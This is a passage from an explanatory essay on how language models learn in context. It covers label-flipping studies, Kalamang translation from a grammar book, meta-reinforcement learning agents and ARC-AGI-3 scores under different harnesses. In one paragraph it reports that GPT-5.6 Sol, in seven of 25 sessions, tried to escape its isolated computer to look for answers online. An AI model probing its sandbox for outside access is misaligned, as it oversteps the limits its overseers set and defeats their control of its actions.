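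Small models hardly changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent accuracy, so it followed the flipped labels most of the time. If it had followed them perfectly with the same underlying skill, it would have scored 9.7 percent. The original GPT-3 fell only to about 50 percent, as if the examples and its prior had canceled out. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that prior knowledge also influenced the LLaMA and Falcon models, which usually did significantly worse with flipped labels even when the prompt held as many examples as would fit.

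Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured two abilities separately. One is task identification, which they call "task recognition". The other, "task learning", is picking up a new relation between inputs and labels. They used three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets:

- Correct labels allow both abilities to contribute.
- Random labels leave only task recognition.
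- Arbitrary symbols, such as 0 for negative and 1 for positive, leave only task learning. The researchers assigned the symbols afresh for every prompt and removed any wording that described the task.

With random labels, even models with 350 million parameters did better than chance after eight examples, but larger models and more examples helped little. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. After 16 examples, GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words. Min's finding therefore held best for small models and short prompts.

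GPT-3 could learn arbitrary labels but not reverse familiar ones, probably because it had stronger prior associations with "positive" than with "0". Further training can strengthen such associations. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had extra training on following instructions. The extra training made the models better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at following flipped labels. Accuracy was scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped ones would score below chance. Ordinary PaLM fell as low as 31 percent, while none of the versions with extra training scored below chance.

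These experiments refute the claim that language models only recognize tasks, but most of them required very little learning. A model that can already tell praise from criticism only has to learn which one goes with "foo". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might be an advanced form of task recognition. Wei and colleagues also used a task with no familiar categories, labeling lists of numbers according to a linear rule, and the largest models could do this too.

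The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. This resembles the competition between strategies in Singh and colleagues' small transformers.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

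A language that is missing from the training data gives a harder test, because a model can't recall words it has never seen. Kalamang hardly appears on the web, but a linguist has published a 500-page grammar of it. In a test called Machine Translation from One Book, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a word list, 375 pairs of translated sentences and material from this grammar, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English.

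They also tested a person who was not fluent in Kalamang. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, warn that this comparison is flawed because the person may have kept learning from the test sentences. The test also had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy.

Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book helped the model translate. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its grammar explanations separately. The scores in the table show how closely the letters and words of each translation match a reference, where 100 is a perfect match.

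| Material in the prompt | Approximate words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Book's example sentences, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

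The book's translated examples alone, less than a fifth of its text, worked as well as the whole book for translating into English and nearly as well for translating into Kalamang. Scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. Once the researchers controlled for this share, the book's explanations gave no significant advantage.

Gemini did learn something new from its context, since it could hardly translate at all without it. But it seems to have learned mainly by finding and reusing words and phrases, not by applying grammar rules. A small translation model whose weights were trained on the book's sentences did about as well as Gemini when translating into Kalamang, scoring 34.2, but scored only 28.6 into English.

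Grammar helped more in another task, where Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a version with its words rearranged. It did best when the prompt combined the book's examples with a plain list of the language's features, such as its word order. Part of the problem may therefore have been how the book explains grammar, since it was written for linguists, not learners. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also a cheaper model from 2024, so a newer one might make better use of the same pages.

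### What more examples add

GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, while Gemini 1.5 Flash could take in a million. Longer contexts made many-shot prompting practical, where a model is given hundreds or thousands of examples instead of a few dozen.

How much extra examples help depends on what the model lacks. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples on familiar kinds of task, where the model had little left to learn once it had recognized the task. In Kalamang translation, however, each new sentence could supply a missing word. Adding 400 sentence pairs to a prompt that already held about 1,200 pairs and a word list raised Gemini's score from 34.7 to 46.6 for translation into English, and from 34.7 to 40.7 for translation into Kalamang.

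The relevance of the examples mattered as well as their number. Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Kalamang with all 1,239 sentence pairs from the book and no word list, compared with 38.9 when it was given a few examples chosen for each word. Aycock and colleagues suggest that useful examples are harder to find in a long prompt.

### Newer models and structures they must infer

Qwen-3 models did well on random functions that Akata and colleagues generated. The models had little to recall, because the functions' values can't have appeared in training. They did about as well with four inputs as with one, although the same number of examples covers a much smaller share of the possible combinations of four inputs. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model was not significantly better than the 14-billion one. Larger versions of GPT-3 had gained more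 from examples, but on this task the gains did not keep increasing with size.

Predicting another value of the same function is a direct use of the examples. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026) asked whether models can also use what they have learned for a different purpose. They placed unrelated words on a grid that the model never saw. The prompt listed the words in the order of a random walk, each step moving to a neighboring square. After enough steps, the model's internal states for neighboring words became similar, and so reflected the layout of the grid.

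The researchers then added to the prompt up to ten examples of a rule such as "move two squares down", which might pair "city" with "wing", and asked for the partner of a new word. The rule is simple for anyone who has worked out the grid, but three sizes of Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 mostly failed. Their best accuracy was about 40 percent, on the smaller, four-by-four grid.

When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, accuracy rose substantially, to over 75 percent for some models, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The models' internal representations of the same words reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule than they had during the walk. The models had formed a useful representation but did not carry it over to the new task, which may explain their errors.

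Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given the coordinates, both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. The experiment is also weak evidence of how models handle everyday prompts, which rarely require them to infer a grid from a list of words.

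In both the Kalamang and grid tasks, models did well when they could look up what they needed in the context, such as a translated word or a pair of coordinates. They did worse when they had to derive it by applying a grammar rule or reconstructing a grid from a walk. Yang and colleagues' invented word endings fall in between, because the prompt defines each ending but the model has to combine them.

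### Why the learning disappears when the context ends

A model that has learned some Kalamang from a prompt knows none of it in the next conversation, because attention works from a temporary record of the current context and doesn't change the weights. The outer loop, which could store what the inner loop learns, has already finished. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

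Developers can keep more material in the context, but this has limits. Behrouz and colleagues report that large models such as GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long texts.

Different tasks in one context can also interfere with one another. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analyzed a simplified attention layer that reads several regression tasks in a row. With standardized inputs and long contexts, its estimate is roughly the average of the coefficients of every task so far:

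estimate after t tasks ≈ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_t) ÷ t

If the first task has a coefficient of 1 and the second has a coefficient of 3, the layer uses about 2 for both. Its predictions are then wrong for the second task and less accurate than before for the first. More examples of each task reduce random error but don't remove this bias. When the tasks are similar, however, the earlier examples can help. A full transformer can attend to some examples more than others, so its errors may be less crude.

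Several groups are trying to make what a model learns last longer. *Cartridges* (2025) describes how to store a long context in a compact form that a model can reuse. *SIEVE* (2026) instead trains a model's weights on knowledge from written material. Both papers test their methods on Kalamang.

Behrouz and colleagues propose a more thorough change. Their design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that keep changing during use, each at its own rate. Blocks that change more often adapt faster but forget sooner. Together, the blocks add several loops between the inner and outer loops.

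In one test, models learned to translate from both Kalamang and Manchu. When each language was presented separately, Hope did at least as well as ordinary in-context learning. When the languages were presented one after the other, ordinary in-context learning scored almost as low as the model did without the material. Hope improved with each added level of memory, and with three extra levels it nearly matched the scores that in-context learning had reached on each language separately.

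Compressing the past into weights also loses detail. In another experiment, small models had to find a long identifier hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. A transformer found it 40.8 percent of the time, but a version of Hope without ordinary attention found it only 24.8 percent of the time. Behrouz and colleagues don't consider forgetting solved. They see it as a natural result of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some old information to make room for new.

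## Can agents learn to explore and master unfamiliar environments?

In most of the experiments so far, someone chose the examples that the learner saw. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to gather its own examples, because it can find out what an action does only by trying it. To learn quickly, it has to explore well and remember what it finds.

### Learning to explore

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and gradually changes its weights so as to earn more. This can take millions of steps for a single video game, and the resulting skill may be useless in the next one. In 2016 two groups used reinforcement learning as an outer loop instead. One was Wang and colleagues, whose network learned Harlow's task. The other was Yan Duan, John Schulman and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network in *RL²* as follows:

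1. A program draws an environment from a large family, such as a maze with a new layout.
2. The agent plays several episodes there, an episode being one attempt from start to finish. At each step, the network receives what the agent observes, its last action, the reward, and a signal if an episode has just ended.
3. The network's memory carries over from one episode to the next. The program clears it only when the environment changes.
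4. The outer loop changes the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes.

Leaving out a discount for later rewards, the objective is:

J(θ) = average over environments of Σₖ (reward in episode k), for k = 1 to K

Training an agent to maximize its total reward over several episodes in the same environment makes exploration worthwhile. Suppose each environment has two levers, and an episode is a single pull. The first lever always gives a reward of 6. The second always gives 10 in half of the environments and always gives nothing in the others. An agent trained to maximize its reward in a single episode should pull the first lever, since the second gives only 5 on average.

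Pulling the first lever in all three episodes earns 18. An agent that tries the second lever once and then stays with the better one earns 5 on average from the first pull and either 20 or 12 from the next two, for an average total of 21. Training on the total reward therefore teaches the agent to explore without a separate reward for curiosity, but only if it can remember the first pull.

Duan and colleagues tested their agent in small three-dimensional mazes with a hidden target. The agent averaged about 52 steps to reach the target in the first episode and about 39 in the second.

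### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

DeepMind applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, moves around a simulated world called XLand. A program creates each task by combining a landscape, objects, a goal, and rules for what happens when objects touch, such as two objects turning into a third that the agent needs. The program can hide some rules, so the agent has to discover them by trial and error. The parts combine into more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

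AdA's memory is a transformer that can look back over several attempts at the same task. During training, the system selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage. DeepMind tested AdA on 30 new hand-designed tasks. With its weights fixed, AdA improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players.

Task diversity helped here too. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million. Larger networks and longer memories also helped. But every task took place in the same kind of world with the same controls, and AdA always received a description of its goal.

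Developers can train language models in a similar way. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt as separate, so a model gets no credit for a failed attempt that reveals something useful. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), Yulun Jiang and colleagues let a model attempt the same task several times and keep written reflections on earlier attempts in its context. Training credited each attempt with some of the reward from later ones. On Minesweeper, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated online shop, the resulting models performed 11 to 19 percent better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks, though these still resembled the training tasks.

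### Games without instructions

The best-known test of how quickly AI systems master new environments is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games released in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, based it on his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The two earlier versions were static puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't give the player any examples, the rules, or even the goal.

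In the games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic interaction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

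The designers tried to limit the prior knowledge that a player could bring. The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals, and they avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols. The designers also checked whether games were too similar to one another. Two games probably were if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random play was not supposed to solve any level after the first more than once in 10,000 tries, though it could sometimes solve the first.

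ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and the other 55 for its annual contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

### How the score works

The score for each level compares the number of actions the agent took with a human baseline:

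level score = (baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100 percent, one that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 30 scores 11 percent. ARC Prize stops an agent that reaches five times the baseline. An agent that beats the baseline can score up to 115 percent on a level, which can make up for a slower level in the same game, but the score for the whole game can't exceed 100 percent.

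Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21, so an agent that completes only the first level gets at most about 5 percent. The total is an average over games, and different results can produce the same total. A score of 62.7 percent could come from completing every level with about 26 percent more actions than the baseline, or from matching the baseline on some levels and never finishing others.

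ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports the human baseline, which comes from tests of 458 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. Each person could attempt a game only once. The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", by which it means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game. On the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

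The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. On the later levels, this group leaves out everyone who got stuck earlier, so a score of 100 percent is well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

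### Models that forgot their own reasoning

At the release in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, with 0.5 percent. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1 and 0.4 percent. ARC Prize later examined 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, both still scored below 1 percent.

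In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same model at 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of static puzzles, so it could usually work out a rule when given examples. OpenAI examined the model's games and found that the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages what the model sees, was partly responsible for the low score.

Models like GPT-5.6 Sol write out private reasoning before they answer. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but it had to interpret the game again at every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

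An inner loop that works through memory can't learn much if the memory keeps disappearing. The agent with two levers would have no reason to try the second lever if it forgot the result. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, replaces old material with a summary when the record gets too long. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

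Whether letting a model keep its earlier reasoning counts as help depends on what the test is for. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes a general system should succeed with only the notes it chooses to keep. But the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so in this respect keeping the reasoning makes the comparison with people fairer.

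### What better software can do with the same weights

Other groups changed much more than the memory settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects. It then writes a program that predicts what each action will do, checks the program against the moves so far, and corrects it when a prediction fails. It can also plan inside the program, where trying out a move uses no actions in the real game.

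Schema scored 98.98 percent on the public games with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This favors Schema somewhat, but the gain is far too large to come from reruns alone.

The developer Jeremy Berman used a simpler arrangement, described in 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report. He gave Anthropic's Opus 5 a computer without internet access, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far. Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, totaling about 12,700 lines of code, without being told to write any. It built a tool for reading the grid in all 25 public games, a search procedure in 23 and a working simulation of the game in nine. It completed 24 of the games and scored 96.2 percent.

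Berman then repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude Code, the Anthropic coding program Opus 5 had worked in. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7 percent and used about three times as many actions as Opus 5. In seven of its 25 sessions, it tried to get out of the isolated computer to look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did. Nothing else in the setup changed, so the difference between 96.2 and 73.7 percent comes from the models, the coding programs or both.

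Together, these experiments show how much the surroundings matter for a single model. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games.

| What surrounded GPT-5.6 Sol | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3 |
| Reasoning kept, with compaction | 38.3 |
| Berman's computer and game log | 73.7 |
| Schema | 95.4 |

The model's weights were the same in every row, so it already had most of the abilities it needed to play well. Under the standard harness, it lacked a way to store and use what it found out. NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar effect for Opus 5, whose result rose from a baseline of 30 percent to 100 percent inside NVIDIA's AVO agent software.

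However, success on the public games is weaker evidence of learning than these numbers suggest. ARC Prize has published recordings of people solving them, and it wrote a simple program that scores 100 percent by replaying human moves. Developers can also adjust their software to games they have seen. In one of ARC Prize's early tests, researchers at Duke University designed a harness around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize (2026) also reports that one contestant in a 2026 competition found that results on the public games poorly predicted scores on the hidden ones.

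The contest gives better evidence because it uses games that the entrants have never seen. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won it with a score of 72.56 percent. The team's earlier entry, which won a prize in June, used a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that wrote and ran its own Python code. Tufa Labs found that this model did worse with ready-made tools than when it improvised. But entrants can prepare a system specifically for such games, so the result may reflect many hours of human work as well as the system's ability to learn.

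### GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a new "provider adapter". The adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations. The table shows how the scores varied with the amount of reasoning the testers asked for.

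| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (percent) | Provider adapter (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The amount of reasoning mattered a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. A model that has to reconstruct its understanding at every turn presumably needs to reason more each time.

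The adapter probably helps not only by retaining reasoning but also through the way it preserves earlier moves and replies. In the last row, it raised the score by more than 60 points even though the model did no private reasoning and so had none to keep. Oddly, Astra did better under the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which that harness carries forward.

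ARC Prize also studied the notes Astra kept under the standard harness. For each game, Astra developed a compact notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each instruction identifies a mechanism by its color. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and later a model of how the guards patrolled. Schema requires a model to work in roughly this way, but Astra seems to do so without being told to.

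*ARC-AGI-3* had predicted such a change, noting that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique that outsiders used and later became part of how developers train language models. If the same thing is happening with explicit models of a game, the division of work between the software and the weights will keep changing.

### How much came from the new weights?

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the adapter's role in Astra's 99.9 percent score. The adapter did add 37 points to Astra's best standard score, but GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two settings in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3 percent, on easier games. Most of the difference between 38.3 and 99.9 percent must come from the model.

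The standard harness allows a cleaner comparison between models because the software around them stays roughly the same. All scores in the next table are for the semi-private games. The later scores come from ARC Prize's own figures and from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on December 4. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent without naming the setup, but that score must come from the adapter, since the model scored 81.2 percent with the standard harness.

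| Model | Listed in 2026 | Standard harness (percent) | Provider adapter (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The best standard score rose from 0.5 to 81.2 percent in about eight months, and software can't explain the increase. Models from three companies now score above 97 percent when they keep their reasoning, so the result doesn't depend on one company's methods either. The rise is steep partly because the scoring formula gives an agent that matches the human baseline nine times as many points as one that takes three times as many actions as the baseline. ARC Prize also observed that once a frontier model understands how a game works,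 it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so intermediate scores on any one game are rare.

Models that do well on static puzzles don't always do well on the games. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a similar puzzle score, 83.9 percent, but scored 72.4 percent on the games. The list doesn't give the setup for either model, so memory settings may account for some of the difference in their game scores. Still, learning from examples someone else has chosen and finding things out for oneself seem to be partly separate abilities, in models as in the training methods described at the start of this section.

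### Efficient in actions

Astra scored 98.6 percent in the adapter run at the maximum setting. It took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems even after those systems could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong.

This is direct evidence of efficient learning within a task. Astra had to discover each game's rules and goal during play, and every exploratory move counted against its score. A system that could win only by trying huge numbers of moves would have scored close to zero. Astra's inner loop, its learning within a game, now needs less interaction with these games than the median successful player does.

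But the measure counts only actions, so it favors a player that thinks a lot before it moves. Reasoning, running code and testing a plan in a simulation all count as zero actions. The people in the study had no scratch pad, could not run code, and had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. They also earned $5 for every game they finished, however many moves they made. Many of them may have pressed keys freely because it was the quickest way to learn, in which case their action counts are higher than they would have been if they had tried to use as few moves as possible.

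The 99.9 percent run cost more than human testers, however. It cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The gap may not last, since Berman's run of Opus 5 on the 25 easier public games cost $540, or less than $22 a game. Better play can also cost less. Under the standard harness, Astra's run at the maximum setting cost $26,098, compared with $49,791 for its run with no reasoning.

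Priors are harder to account for. Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience together, and counting actions measures only the experience within a game. The designers tried to hold priors equal by using ideas that nearly everyone has, but a frontier model has also trained on an enormous amount of text and code, including much about how games work and how to write programs that solve them. People also bring years of experience, and some have played many video games. Nobody knows how to compare these two histories on a single scale, so the result doesn't show that Astra is the more efficient learner in Chollet's full sense.

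### Closed games and possible practice

The games are also much simpler than most real situations. The same action in the same state always has the same result, every level has a definite solution, and nothing changes while the player thinks. A program can therefore describe a game exactly, and a plan that works in the program will work in the game. In a business negotiation or a biology laboratory, the same action can have different results on different days, and the criteria for success may be unclear.

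ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of artificial general intelligence, and that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, calls the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but considers its robustness the key question. He expects it to have many problems on open-ended tasks and to perform best where a computer can check the answers. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as discovering hidden rules.

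It is also unclear whether developers trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* had warned that a company could have a model generate large numbers of puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until the puzzles cover most of what a test might contain. The foundation believes this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, deliberately or not. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colors for the numbers in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or said which number stood for which color.

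ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder by keeping most of its games private and different from the public ones. That prevents a model from memorizing solutions, but developers can still train it on thousands of invented games with colored grids, hidden rules and a few keys. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had several months between the release of the public games and their first scores above 90 percent, and outsiders don't know what their models were trained on in that time.

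Even with such practice, Astra still had to work out each hidden game for itself, so its low action counts would reflect real learning. But the companies would have done for puzzle games what DeepMind did with XLand, where an agent trained on billions of tasks learned new ones quickly as long as they were set in the same kind of world. The scores would then be good evidence of learned efficiency on games of this kind, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

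## Is learning efficiency just another acquired skill?

Suppose OpenAI did train GPT-6 Astra on thousands of invented puzzle games. Its quick learning in ARC Prize's hidden games would then come from practice, as a chess player's strength does. On one view, efficiency gained from training is a skill like any other, and its task is learning. A learner is good at this task if it does well on new cases after few examples. The skill's scope is the range of tasks on which it works.

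The best argument that learning efficiency is an acquired skill comes from how developers produce fast learners. Kirsch and colleagues trained transformers to reduce the area under their error curve, which rewards fast learning just as another developer might reward good chess. The resulting abilities also behave like skills. Practice on coins that land heads 90% or 10% of the time makes an ideal learner fast with those coins and very bad with others. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the ability to learn from context faded once training favored something else.

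### Skill and the process that produces it

Chollet argues that skill and intelligence differ in kind, because intelligence is a process and skill is what it produces. If an engineer writes a program to answer one type of IQ question, the intelligence belongs to the engineer, and the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. Strong chess suggests intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have had a general ability to learn. It doesn't suggest the same about a chess program, because the developer may have found a way to produce the skill without that ability.

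Chollet allows, however, that skill at a task would demonstrate intelligence, but only if the task were to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. Meta-learning trains a system on this kind of task, though usually over a narrow range of tasks.

In Chollet's formalism, an "intelligent system" takes in experience and produces a "skill program", which then handles new situations on its own. A meta-trained network fits both descriptions, because it is the fixed product of gradient descent and it also turns examples of a new task into new behavior. The distinction between process and product is real, but it doesn't rule out learning an ability to learn, because one process can produce another.

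A middle position is that the answer depends on how wide a range of tasks is considered. Chollet says that general intelligence comes in degrees, and he compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they would fail almost everywhere else in the universe. Human minds have similar limits. People are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

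If human learning has a limited scope, then "skill" and "general capacity" are better understood as the narrow and wide ends of one scale. This position seems the most defensible, but it doesn't settle how wide a trained learner's scope can become.

### What does the first learning?

Some ability to learn must come from something other than learning, because if every learner owed its efficiency to earlier learning, none could have started. The thesis that learning efficiency is an acquired skill can still be true, since it concerns only the efficiency gained from training.

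People supply most of a neural network's initial learning ability by choosing gradient descent, the loss and the architecture. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) found that even random weights favor simple sequences. When untrained versions of GPT-2 generated sequences of ten binary symbols, those that repeat a short pattern, such as 0101010101, appeared far more often than they would in coin tosses. Trained versions favored them more strongly. An untrained network can therefore predict the next symbol of a simple sequence better than chance.

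Some systems do surprisingly well without practice on other tasks. Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI without pretraining* (2025) describes CompressARC, which starts from random weights for every ARC puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, searching for a short description of it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters, takes about 20 minutes per puzzle and solves 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC test.

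Practice on other puzzles can help a lot. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (2026) describes a small transformer that solved 44 percent of the puzzles after training from scratch on many of them together, but only about 20 percent when its developer trained it on each puzzle separately. Removing a built-in way of representing positions in a grid lowered the score to 24 percent, so this feature mattered about as much here as learning from other puzzles. But ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) found that learning across puzzles did little for another small system. Most of that system's performance came from memorizing solutions to the particular puzzles in the evaluation.

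In animals, evolution supplies the unlearned part. Chollet suggests that people are born with some knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and space, much of it shared with other primates. They may also have built-in assumptions about how to learn, for example that events have causes and that complicated things are made of simpler parts. Harlow's monkeys presumably brought something similar to their first problem. The regress ends with evolution because natural selection needs only inherited variation and differences in survival, not an existing learner.

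### Why no learner is efficient at everything

The "no free lunch" theorems set a limit on any learner, whether people designed it or training produced it. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learners are equally accurate on unseen cases if we average over every possible task and weight each one equally.

To see why, suppose each of three mushrooms is either safe or poisonous, which gives eight possible combinations. A learner finds out whether the first two are safe and has to predict the third. Two combinations fit what it has seen, and the third mushroom is safe in one and poisonous in the other, so any guess is right in half of the cases. A learner that beats chance on some tasks must therefore do worse than chance on others.

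Efficiency therefore always depends on a match between a learner and some family of tasks. This supports the thesis, since it rules out a capacity to learn everything quickly. But Goldblum and colleagues reply that an average over all possible tasks has little bearing on the real world, because nearly all possible datasets are random noise. The chance that a random string of bits has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself is less than one in 500,000, while real data usually has much shorter descriptions. If most real tasks tend to be simple, one learner that prefers simple answers could do well on most of them.

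To test this, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on the images. The networks still learned to classify the rows well, although neighboring pixels had no special relation to each other. GPT-3 also assigned higher probabilities to simpler number sequences. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest arithmetic formula that produces the sequence.

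A system could also choose a different method for each task. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 held-out examples to pick the best of 100 million models, the chosen model's accuracy on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on those examples. The risk of picking a model that only did well by luck grows slowly with the number of candidates.

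But a general preference for simplicity is a weak prior. Many simple rules fit three or four examples, so a learner that needs only that many must have a more specific prior. The language model trained on invented byte sequences had a broad prior and needed about 200,000 words of English to reach its best predictions. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many simple algorithms.

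The theorems therefore rule out a learner that is efficient on every conceivable task, but not one that is efficient on most of the tasks people care about. A "general" capacity can only mean one that covers a very wide range of tasks.

### Does pretraining count as experience or as a prior?

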